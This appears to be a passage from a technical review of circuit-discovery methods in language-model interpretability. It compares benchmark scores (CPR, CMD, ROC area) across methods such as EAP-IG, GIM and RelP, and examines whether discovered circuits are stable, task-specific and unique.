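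Both scores also depend mostly on large circuits, because the share of edges is on a linear scale. Calculated from the ten circuit sizes, the weights are 0.40 for the 50% circuit, 0.25 for the full model, 0.20 for the 20% circuit and 0.034 for the five smallest circuits together. Random circuits in GPT-2 Small scored exactly 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD, the values these weights give if faithfulness stays at zero until the circuit contains every edge.

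This makes small differences in CMD hard to interpret. Suppose a method's circuits are useless up to 2% of the edges, about 650 in GPT-2 Small, and perfect from 5% onward. Its CMD would be 0.03, the same as EAP's actual score on the indirect-object task in that model. EAP's real curve probably looks different, but we can't tell from the score whether its small circuits work, and those are the circuits people would try to read.

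### Results for the baseline methods

The next table averages the public test scores over all eleven combinations. The CPR averages come from the paper on GIM by Edin and colleagues, except for the node method's. That average and all the CMD averages are calculated from the scores that Mueller and colleagues published.

| Method | Average CPR (higher is better) | Average CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
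| GIM | 2.13 | comparable to EAP-IG |
| EAP-IG over inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG over activations | 1.30 | 0.09 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Information flow routes | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Random | 0.27 | 0.72 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG over inputs was the best of their baselines on average. It beat plain EAP clearly on CPR but only very slightly on CMD. Information flow routes did only somewhat better than chance. This method scores an edge by how closely the source's output resembles the target's input, and it uses no counterfactual prompt.

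Node methods are at a disadvantage because each node counts as all of its outgoing edges, which quickly uses up the budget. Even so, node attribution with integrated gradients had the highest CPR (1.87) of any baseline on the colour questions in Llama 3.1.

EAP's average CMD rose from 0.08 to 0.19 when it used mean activations instead of counterfactual ones to find circuits. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the evaluation also uses counterfactual activations, which gives an advantage to methods that search with them.

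Uniform gradient sampling, the learned mask that did well on both small models, needed too much memory for the larger ones, even on an 80-gigabyte GPU. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, it had a CPR of 0.97 and a CMD of 0.03. These add up to 1, as expected for a curve that climbs to 1 and stays there. By CPR alone, this nearly ideal curve ranks below EAP, which scored 1.20.

### GIM and the sign of an edge

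Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the benchmark by running EAP with GIM's modified backward pass, which took about as much computation as plain EAP. GIM had a higher CPR than EAP-IG over inputs in all eleven combinations. The gap was largest on the colour questions in Qwen-2.5, where GIM scored 2.47 and EAP-IG scored 1.16. It was smallest on arithmetic, at 1.09 against 0.99, although Edin and colleagues say the gains were particularly pronounced on multi-step tasks such as arithmetic and ARC.

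GIM did not have the highest score in every case. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, exact edge patching scored 2.30, compared with 2.24 for GIM. Edin and colleagues also left node methods out of their comparison, and the node score for Llama 3.1 on the colour questions is 1.87, higher than GIM's 1.65.

On CMD, GIM performed only about as well as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones, which would affect CPR but not CMD, because the circuits for CMD are chosen without regard to the sign of an edge's score.

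The high CPR values fit that explanation. The full model adds 0.25 to every method's CPR, so to reach 2.13 the smaller circuits need a weighted average faithfulness of about 2.5. Most of that weight falls on circuits with 20% or 50% of the edges. GIM's advantage therefore comes mostly from large circuits that exaggerate the model's preference for the answer because they omit the edges opposing it.

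Edin and colleagues object to CMD for a different reason. If a method correctly identifies a component that strongly opposes the answer, that component enters the circuit early, and it can lower faithfulness and worsen CMD while the circuit is too small to include the components that offset it. But leaving out opposing components also worsens CMD, because faithfulness overshoots, as method B shows. The objection is strongest for small circuits, which hardly affect the score.

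### Relevance patching on Llama 3.1

Arora and colleagues ran relevance patching (RelP) on the benchmark's five Llama 3.1 tasks. Its average CMD was 0.08, the same as plain EAP's, although RelP had the best score on three of the five tasks. They reported the best of the RelP variants they tried, which favours RelP a little. The result is modest given that RelP did much better than integrated gradients at finding small neuron circuits in the same model.

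One reason is that the benchmark's nodes are whole heads and MLPs, so errors in the estimates for individual neurons can cancel when added together. Suppose three neurons in an MLP have true effects of 4, 1 and −1, and a method estimates them as 1, 4 and −1. A researcher who keeps only the neuron with the highest estimate will keep the wrong one. But both sets add up to 4, so the method's score for the whole MLP is exactly right.

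The mix of nodes also matters. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads and only 32 MLPs, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP's improvement over attribution patching was usually small for attention outputs. The improvement was larger for whole MLPs, but it was measured as agreement with patching. Finding a circuit only requires the right edges to score above the cutoff, so an important MLP may still be included even if its score is badly estimated.

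Plain EAP also left little room for improvement. Its CMD was already 0.01 on both the indirect-object and arithmetic tasks in Llama 3.1, so the average depends almost entirely on the three multiple-choice datasets. Scores on those datasets are not very stable. On the public test sets, EAP averages 0.08 over the five Llama tasks and EAP-IG over inputs averages 0.10. On the private sets, EAP averages 0.11 and EAP-IG over inputs stays at 0.10, which reverses their order. Most of the change comes from ARC Easy, where EAP's CMD rises from 0.11 to 0.20. Differences of one or two hundredths in these averages are too small to rank the methods.

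CPR can change much more between the public and private test sets. For Llama 3.1 on ARC Challenge, EAP-IG over inputs had a CPR of 0.98 on the public set and 0.31 on the private one, close to the random score of 0.25. Its CMD was 0.22 on both. Each set has 586 questions, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the drop in CPR. The signed ranking may generalise badly to new questions, or one of the figures may be wrong.

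### Ensembles and learned masks in the 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark for an open competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. One version averaged the edge scores from EAP and the two kinds of EAP-IG. Another initialized edge pruning, a slower method that learns a mask over all the edges, with the EAP-IG scores so that it converged sooner. A hybrid version averaged the learned mask with the three sets of gradient scores.

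Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores and changed how they selected edges. An edge's score can be positive on some prompts and negative on others, so they resampled the training data many times and dropped the edges whose sign was unstable. They then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that had the highest positive scores and the rest with those that had the largest absolute scores, a compromise between the selection rules for CPR and CMD. Finally, they replaced greedy circuit construction with integer linear programming, which optimises the set of edges as a whole.

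The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored complete paths from the input to the output instead of individual edges. Their method removes the effect of one path and leaves the others intact, whereas removing an edge affects every path that uses it.

Arad and colleagues describe all the results as private test scores, but their scores for the older baselines match the public scores from Mueller and colleagues. The table below therefore uses the private baseline scores that Mueller and colleagues published, which should make the comparison fairer. Both tasks are indirect-object identification.

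| Method | GPT-2 Small, CPR | GPT-2 Small, CMD | Qwen-2.5, CPR | Qwen-2.5, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG over inputs (baseline) | 1.89 | 0.03 | 1.73 | 0.02 |
| Exact edge patching (baseline) | 2.39 | 0.01 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| Average of three gradient methods | 2.11 | 0.02 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Learned mask started from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 0.03 | 1.71 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid of all four | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
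| Improved edge selection | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The hybrid had the best CPR on both models, though it only narrowly beat exact patching in GPT-2 Small. The entries had similar CMD scores, except for path scoring, which failed on Qwen-2.5. Compared with the private baselines, improved edge selection did not raise CPR on these two models, but it raised CPR from 2.04 to 2.39 on the same task in Llama 3.1. On the colour questions in Llama 3.1, however, its CMD was worse, at 0.45 compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG over inputs.

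Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the metric. They did not compare running times. The ensemble results cover only three of the eleven combinations, all on the two smallest models, so we don't know whether the gains from a learned mask would extend to a model with 8 billion parameters.

Edin and colleagues later used the public test set to compare the hybrid with GIM, which does not train a mask, on those three combinations. The two were nearly equal on indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, where GIM scored 2.24 and the hybrid 2.23. GIM scored higher on the same task in Qwen-2.5, at 2.02 against 1.88, and much higher on the colour questions, at 2.47 against 1.22.

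### Models with known circuits

Faithfulness tests can't show whether a circuit contains the correct edges, because nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary language model. Some researchers therefore build models whose circuits they know in advance.

One way to get a transformer with a known circuit is to compile it. Tracr compiles a short program into a set of weights, so its user knows which head or MLP carries out each step. But training would rarely produce such weights, because in a compiled model every variable has its own direction and most weights are zero.

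*InterpBench* (2024) offers a compromise with 86 "semi-synthetic" transformers trained by gradient descent. During training, researchers replace a node's activation with its value from another input, and the training objective requires the output to change just as it would if the matching variable in the program had changed. A stricter version also requires nodes outside the intended circuit to have no effect on the output. *InterpBench* reports that the stricter version produced the intended circuits and the older one did not.

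When the circuit is known, every edge has a correct label, inside or outside. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve, the kind of curve Syed and colleagues used. This area is the probability that a random circuit edge ranks above a random edge outside the circuit. Suppose two circuit edges score 0.9 and 0.3, and three other edges score 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The circuit edge ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the area is 0.83.

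On the *InterpBench* models, ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, identified circuits substantially better than an older learned-mask method. EAP-IG, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of removing each edge, showed no statistically significant difference from ACDC.

Mueller and colleagues included one model of this type in MIB. The model has six layers with four heads each and implements a simplified circuit for indirect-object identification. Training it took 70 hours on one H100 GPU.

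| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG over activations | 0.81 |
| EAP with mean activations | 0.78 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (learned mask) | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG over inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

The methods rank very differently here than on ordinary models. Information flow routes tie with EAP-IG over inputs here, but on ordinary models they were far behind it on both CPR and CMD. Using mean activations hurt EAP on ordinary models and seems to help slightly on this one. Gaps of a few hundredths may mean nothing, because the results come from a single small model and even the random scores missed their expected value of 0.5 by 0.06.

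Exact patching's score of 0.28 is strange because it is well below 0.5, which means that circuit edges systematically ranked below the others. Mueller and colleagues offer the same two explanations for this as for the method's failure on Qwen-2.5, but one of them, a small sample, would add noise and pull the score toward 0.5. Reversing the order would give a score of 0.72, in line with the other methods. A difference in sign convention could have caused the reversal, though the published scores don't settle whether it did.

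*InterpBench* presents its models as a worst-case test, on the grounds that a method that fails on them will also fail on state-of-the-art language models. This reasoning holds only if the semi-synthetic models are easier in every respect, and they may just be different. Their training suppresses any influence from outside the circuit. But in GPT-2 Small, backup heads take over when Wang and colleagues remove the name movers, and thousands of edges have small effects. Semi-synthetic models don't test how a method handles either problem. Good results on them rule out some basic errors, but researchers still need to test the method's circuits in the model they want to explain.

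### Comparisons outside the benchmark

Seth and colleagues point out that MIB and *InterpBench* rank methods on fixed datasets, so researchers can't use them directly on other behaviours they want to study. Their toolkit, CircuitKIT, recommends EAP-IG as the default, which agrees with the results for the original baselines. It also includes RelP as a research-stage method, which they have validated only on indirect-object identification in GPT-2.

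Researchers also continue to publish new methods with other tests. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rank attention heads and MLP weight matrices without counterfactual prompts. For each prompt, they average the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights over several paraphrases. Within each attention or MLP block, they look for the main directions these averaged gradients share across prompts. A head or matrix ranks highly if the gradients in its block agree with each other and it accounts for much of the shared directions.

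On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, they report results that match or beat those of EAP and its variants. But their test replaces the activations of the highest-ranked units with counterfactual ones and leaves the rest of the model running, whereas MIB ablates everything outside the circuit. If a model has two redundant mechanisms, the same circuit could pass one test and fail the other, so these results can't be compared directly with MIB scores.

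Zhang and colleagues also compared their ranking with the manual circuit for indirect-object identification, and every head in their top ten belonged to it. That would be very unlikely by chance, since the manual circuit has only 26 of the model's 144 heads. But those ten heads are only 38% of the circuit, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method ranks the other 16.

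## Whether circuit scores are stable, specific and independent of the test

A faithfulness score describes one circuit, on one set of prompts, under one kind of ablation. A high score doesn't show that another ablation would give the same result or that the method would find the same circuit twice. It also doesn't show that the circuit is specific to this task or that no other circuit would score as well.

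Even a perfect score can be weak evidence for a circuit. On the indirect-object task in Gemma 2 2B, Seth and colleagues found a circuit that recovered all of the model's metric under counterfactual patching but did only 1.2 times as well as a random circuit of the same size.

### Scores that change with the ablation

Zero ablation removes a component's entire output, including the part that is the same for every prompt. Mean and counterfactual ablation keep that part, so a component's score can depend on which method is used.

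*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions hardly changed the preference. A neuron's activation typically had a size of 2.53 and differed by only 0.12 from its average on the other questions. The model depends on this nearly constant signal, but the signal doesn't indicate which capital is right. The neurons may still carry something that all the questions share, such as the two-option format.

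Changing the ablation can also reverse the ranking of methods. Seth and colleagues used their toolkit, CircuitKIT, to score six methods in two ways on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. For the first score, they replaced the activations on edges outside the circuit with counterfactual ones. For the second, they set the components outside the circuit to zero.

| Method | Counterfactual patching | Zero ablation |
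|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP (EAP-IG with a path adapted to the model) | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| CD-T (splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts) | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| IBCircuit (learned mask) | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 |

EAP-GP ties for first on one score and comes fifth on the other, while CD-T moves from fourth to first. The replacement value may not fully explain the reversal, because one test ablates edges and the other nodes. The scores also vary between runs. In a demonstration of the toolkit on the same model and task, EAP-IG scored 0.97 and 0.33, though some settings may have differed.

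Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation test: the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes, edges or paths, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of patching, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, described the indirect-object circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. A node test leaves every output of an included head intact, even along edges outside the circuit.

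The direction of patching also affects the score, for a similar reason. If a researcher inserts the circuit's original activations into a counterfactual run, the signal can leave the circuit and reach the output by other edges. Ablating everything outside the circuit during an original run keeps the signal inside it. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task a circuit has to perform. If the score changes while the circuit stays the same, the attribution method didn't cause the change.

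Some conclusions survive a change of ablation method. Li and Subramani removed circuits from five models by zero ablation, then repeated the tests with mean ablation. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For neuron circuits, the correlation was 0.86 for those found with EAP-IG and 0.80 for those found with relevance patching (RelP).

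### Extreme scores on single prompts

Faithfulness is a ratio, so it becomes unreliable when its denominator is small. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) measured how far faithfulness was from 1 on individual prompts. On one subject–verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 Small, the distance was 0.27 for a 31-edge circuit but rose to about 80 for larger circuits.

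If the full model's metric changes by 4.0 between the counterfactual and original prompts, and the circuit's changes by 3.6, the distance is 0.1. If the model's metric changes by only 0.02 and the circuit's by 0.42, the distance is 20, although the gap between circuit and model is 0.4 in both cases. Wu and colleagues found that the prompts with the worst scores were those on which the model's metric barely changed, and that the absolute gaps on these prompts tended to be smaller than on other prompts.

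This is mostly a fault of the test, and averaging the metrics over prompts before dividing largely avoids it. But Wu and colleagues also found that attribution scores are spread over more edges when the model's response is weak. A circuit of fixed size then captures a smaller share of the total, so part of the poor score reflects a real shortfall in the circuit.

### New samples and new settings

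Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They resampled each dataset 100 times, drawing prompts with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each version. They measured the overlap of two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. Across three tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, the average overlap was 0.56 for resampled datasets, 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

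On average, paraphrasing disturbed circuits less than resampling did, which seems odd. But the averages aren't quite comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement. For Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the circuits for that task disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the settings while keeping the data fixed. On the indirect-object task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, seven variants of EAP gave tiny circuits (sizes 3 to 12), and one overlapped with the median circuit by only 0.07. But all seven disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their variation isn't evidence of how much faithful circuits vary. The year-comparison task gives better evidence because six of the seven circuits disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts. Their overlap with the median circuit was still as low as 0.09.

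To find the source of the variation, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. When EAP was used to estimate the effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The variation in the exact effects reflects real differences between prompts, and the additional variation comes from EAP's approximation.

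Averaging over prompts reduces both. With 100 independent prompts, an edge whose standard deviation equals its mean has a standard error of 10% of that mean. An edge that scores far above the cutoff should therefore stay in the circuit, while edges near the cutoff can easily move in or out. The Jaccard index counts the loss of one of these borderline edges as heavily as the loss of the most important edge. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

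Larger units are easier to select consistently. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG with three random seeds on six models and got average overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92, but they measured the overlap in heads and MLPs rather than edges. GPT-2 Small has 156 heads and MLPs, compared with 32,491 edges, so there are far fewer units with scores near the cutoff.

Some of the instability comes from how EAP-IG weights its gradients. Wu and colleagues instead score edges by conductance, a method they call CEAP. They prove that when the effects of several branches add up, conductance ranks the branches by their patching effects, but EAP-IG may not. If a second branch adds $0.8t$ to the metric in the earlier example, where $y = t^2$ and the metric was $y^2$, the true effects are 1 and 0.8. EAP-IG gives 0.67 and 0.8, which reverses their order.

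In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful.

### Two analysts, one model

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether two competent analysts making reasonable choices would report the same circuit. The European Union's AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk systems work, motivates the question. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations of discovery method, ablation, counterfactual, metric, size threshold, prompt variant and seed on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether its components lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

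Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. Pairs of these combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The early layers dominated in 48% of the circuits and the late layers in 44%, so analysts would often contradict each other about where the computation happens. Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, lowered the disagreement to 59%, while fixing the seed hardly changed it.

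The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges, but this figure exaggerates the disagreement. A third of the circuits had 10 edges, while the median size was 200. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 200-edge one, their overlap is only 5%. The pool is also unbalanced, because 52% of the surviving combinations used the same metric out of the four.

Mahale's comparison of circuits of equal size is fairer. When the statement named only the dominant layers, these circuits disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The methods find real information about the model, but not enough for two analysts to agree reliably. The study covers one small model and one task.

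### Rephrased prompts

Some variation between circuits comes from the model itself, so better scoring can't remove it. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates on the indirect-object and year-comparison tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

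These results are compatible with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased datasets. If every dataset mixes several templates, the averaged circuit can be stable even though no single template uses exactly that circuit.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for what people regard as one task, and that finding a complete circuit for it may be impossible because the task can be phrased in unlimited ways. Their evidence for the first claim is mainly attribution scores and overlaps, which don't establish that the circuits compute the answer differently. They do give one case in which the difference matters. A circuit that promoted plural verbs on one prompt promoted singular verbs when they patched it into the model's run on another prompt.

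They also tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, hoping that these would use one circuit for every template. Overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser. But for one of the two tasks, overlap with the other task's circuits rose by a similar amount, so the models may have reused the same few neurons for everything.

Zhang and colleagues try to make circuit discovery more consistent by basing their ranking on gradients averaged over paraphrases. With $M$ paraphrases, the variation due to wording shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$.

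Averaging scores over phrasings should make the ranking less sensitive to wording. But if two phrasings activate different mechanisms, as Wu and colleagues argue, the average will blend them, and a stable ranking could describe a mechanism the model uses for neither phrasing.

### Circuits that damage every task

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are consistent from prompt to prompt and specific to their task. They used two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, colour questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge.

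For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest scores as the prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits. They measured consistency as the share of a prompt's circuit that was also in the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated the task's circuit and the other tasks' circuits in turn, and compared the drops in accuracy on the task.

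| Circuit | Median consistency | Extra damage from the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. Results for sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B were close to those for neurons.

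The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The circuits of heads and MLPs that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

Specificity is low partly because of the circuit size. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLPs, so the top 10% is 23 units. MLPs made up more than 93% of its EAP-IG circuits, and the model has only 26 MLPs. Any two such circuits must therefore overlap heavily, and setting most of a model's MLPs to zero would probably ruin its performance on any task.

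Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with a random set of components from outside it, matched for size and mix of heads and MLPs. Removing the circuit usually did more damage than removing the random set, which supports a causal role. In Gemma, though, a circuit with about 20 MLPs leaves too few outside it for a matching set. A random control also can't establish specificity, because removing a unit that every task needs will do more damage than removing a random one. Yavuz's 12 neurons also passed the random control, although their values could be exchanged freely between questions.

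Circuits may also share components because the model actually uses the same ones for different tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLPs and 3 attention heads. One of the heads attends mostly to the token that marks the beginning of the text, and the other two attend to relevant tokens whatever the task. Li and Subramani suggest that such components are general-purpose. If so, the attribution method is right to include them, but the result should not be called a circuit for one task.

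Shared circuits can still contain task-specific parts. When Li and Subramani removed only the components in addition's circuit that were not in another task's, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks. Addition was the only task with this pattern.

### Several circuits that pass

Suppose the model needs only one of two heads, A or B, to give the right answer. The metric is 3 if at least one is intact and −3 if both are ablated.

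| Circuit | Metric with only the circuit intact | Faithfulness | Metric with the circuit ablated | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A and B | 3 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| A, B and an irrelevant head | 3 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

All four circuits have perfect faithfulness. If we also ask for the smallest circuit, A and B tie. Requiring a completeness of 0 rules out both, and the smallest remaining circuit is A and B together. The model is the same throughout, so the unique answer comes from the criteria we chose.

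*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) confirms the problem in networks small enough to check every candidate. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Starting from algorithms instead of circuits did not remove the ambiguity, because several algorithms perfectly passed an intervention test, in which swapping the network's internal values should change its output as the algorithm predicts.

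Yavuz looked for alternatives in larger models, using two-step questions such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question about the country alone often changed the answer from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons in each case. Replacing all 12 changed the preferred answer in 28 cases across three models. In 17 of these, there were two subsets with no neurons in common, and replacing either one was enough to change the answer.

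These subsets are not necessarily backups like A and B. If A and B are backups, patching one leaves the right answer in place, whereas patching either of Yavuz's subsets changes it. Simple addition can explain this. Suppose the model prefers the right answer by 4, and patching any one of four neurons lowers that preference by 2.5. Patching any two then changes the answer, so the four neurons can be split into two separate pairs that each do so. An additive model fit the effects of the subsets fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.84 and 0.90. Separate subsets were also more common when the initial preference was below 4 (13 of 15 cases) than above it (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results. The experiment shows that a successful intervention doesn't identify a unique group of neurons, but it doesn't show that the model has backup copies of the mechanism.

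Mahale compared how the discovered circuits behave and found that they agreed hardly more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015. This is evidence against one possible defence, that different circuits are interchangeable descriptions of the same mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which may come from small samples or poor approximations, from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. A better attribution method can reduce instability, but non-identifiability comes from the criteria, since even exact scores give no basis for choosing between A and B.

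### Formal tests and panels of checks

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns three requirements into statistical tests. A circuit should preserve the model's performance, contain all the information critical to the task, and be as small as possible. Each test compares the circuit with a reference distribution, such as the faithfulness of randomly sampled circuits. For example, if 4 of 999 random circuits score at least as well as the candidate, the p-value is $(4+1)/(999+1) = 0.005$.

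Such a test would have exposed the weak result for Gemma at the beginning of this section. The test's strength depends on the circuits used for comparison, because random circuits are usually easy to beat when most edges have little effect. The test also can't show that a circuit is unique, since both A and B in the example would pass against random circuits.

Seth and colleagues respond to the weaknesses of single scores with a panel of six checks:

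- Causal patching replaces the edges outside the circuit with counterfactual activations.
- Ablation removes the components outside the circuit by a method that the user chooses.
- Stability compares circuits from different samples by overlap and by the rank correlation of their scores.
- Robustness repeats the patching test with paraphrases, distracting sentences and other counterfactuals.
- The baseline check compares the circuit with random circuits and with circuits chosen by the size of their weights.
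- Generalisation tests the circuit on a related task without searching again.

An optional seventh check repeats the discovery and measures how much the effect of an intervention varies from circuit to circuit.

The panel helps locate a fault. If one fixed circuit gets different scores under two ablations, the difference comes from the test. If the circuit changes between samples while the settings stay the same, the cause is either the discovery step or the variety of the prompts, and exact patching on a small model can help show which.

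Agreement within the panel doesn't prove that a mechanism is unique. CD-T scored 0.89 and 1.00 on the first two checks, yet its 15 highest-ranked components included none of the 15 attention heads that Seth and colleagues took from the manual indirect-object circuit. The lack of overlap is partly due to how that list was defined, since it excludes MLPs and 12 of CD-T's components were MLPs. But the other three were attention heads that weren't on the list.

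Méloux and colleagues propose reporting a distribution over circuits instead of a single circuit. To reveal components that can substitute for each other, the distribution would have to record which components occur together. If heads A and B each appear in half the circuits, they could be substitutes, or they could just be unimportant heads near the cutoff. If every circuit contains exactly one of them, they are probably substitutes, and ablating both together would test that.
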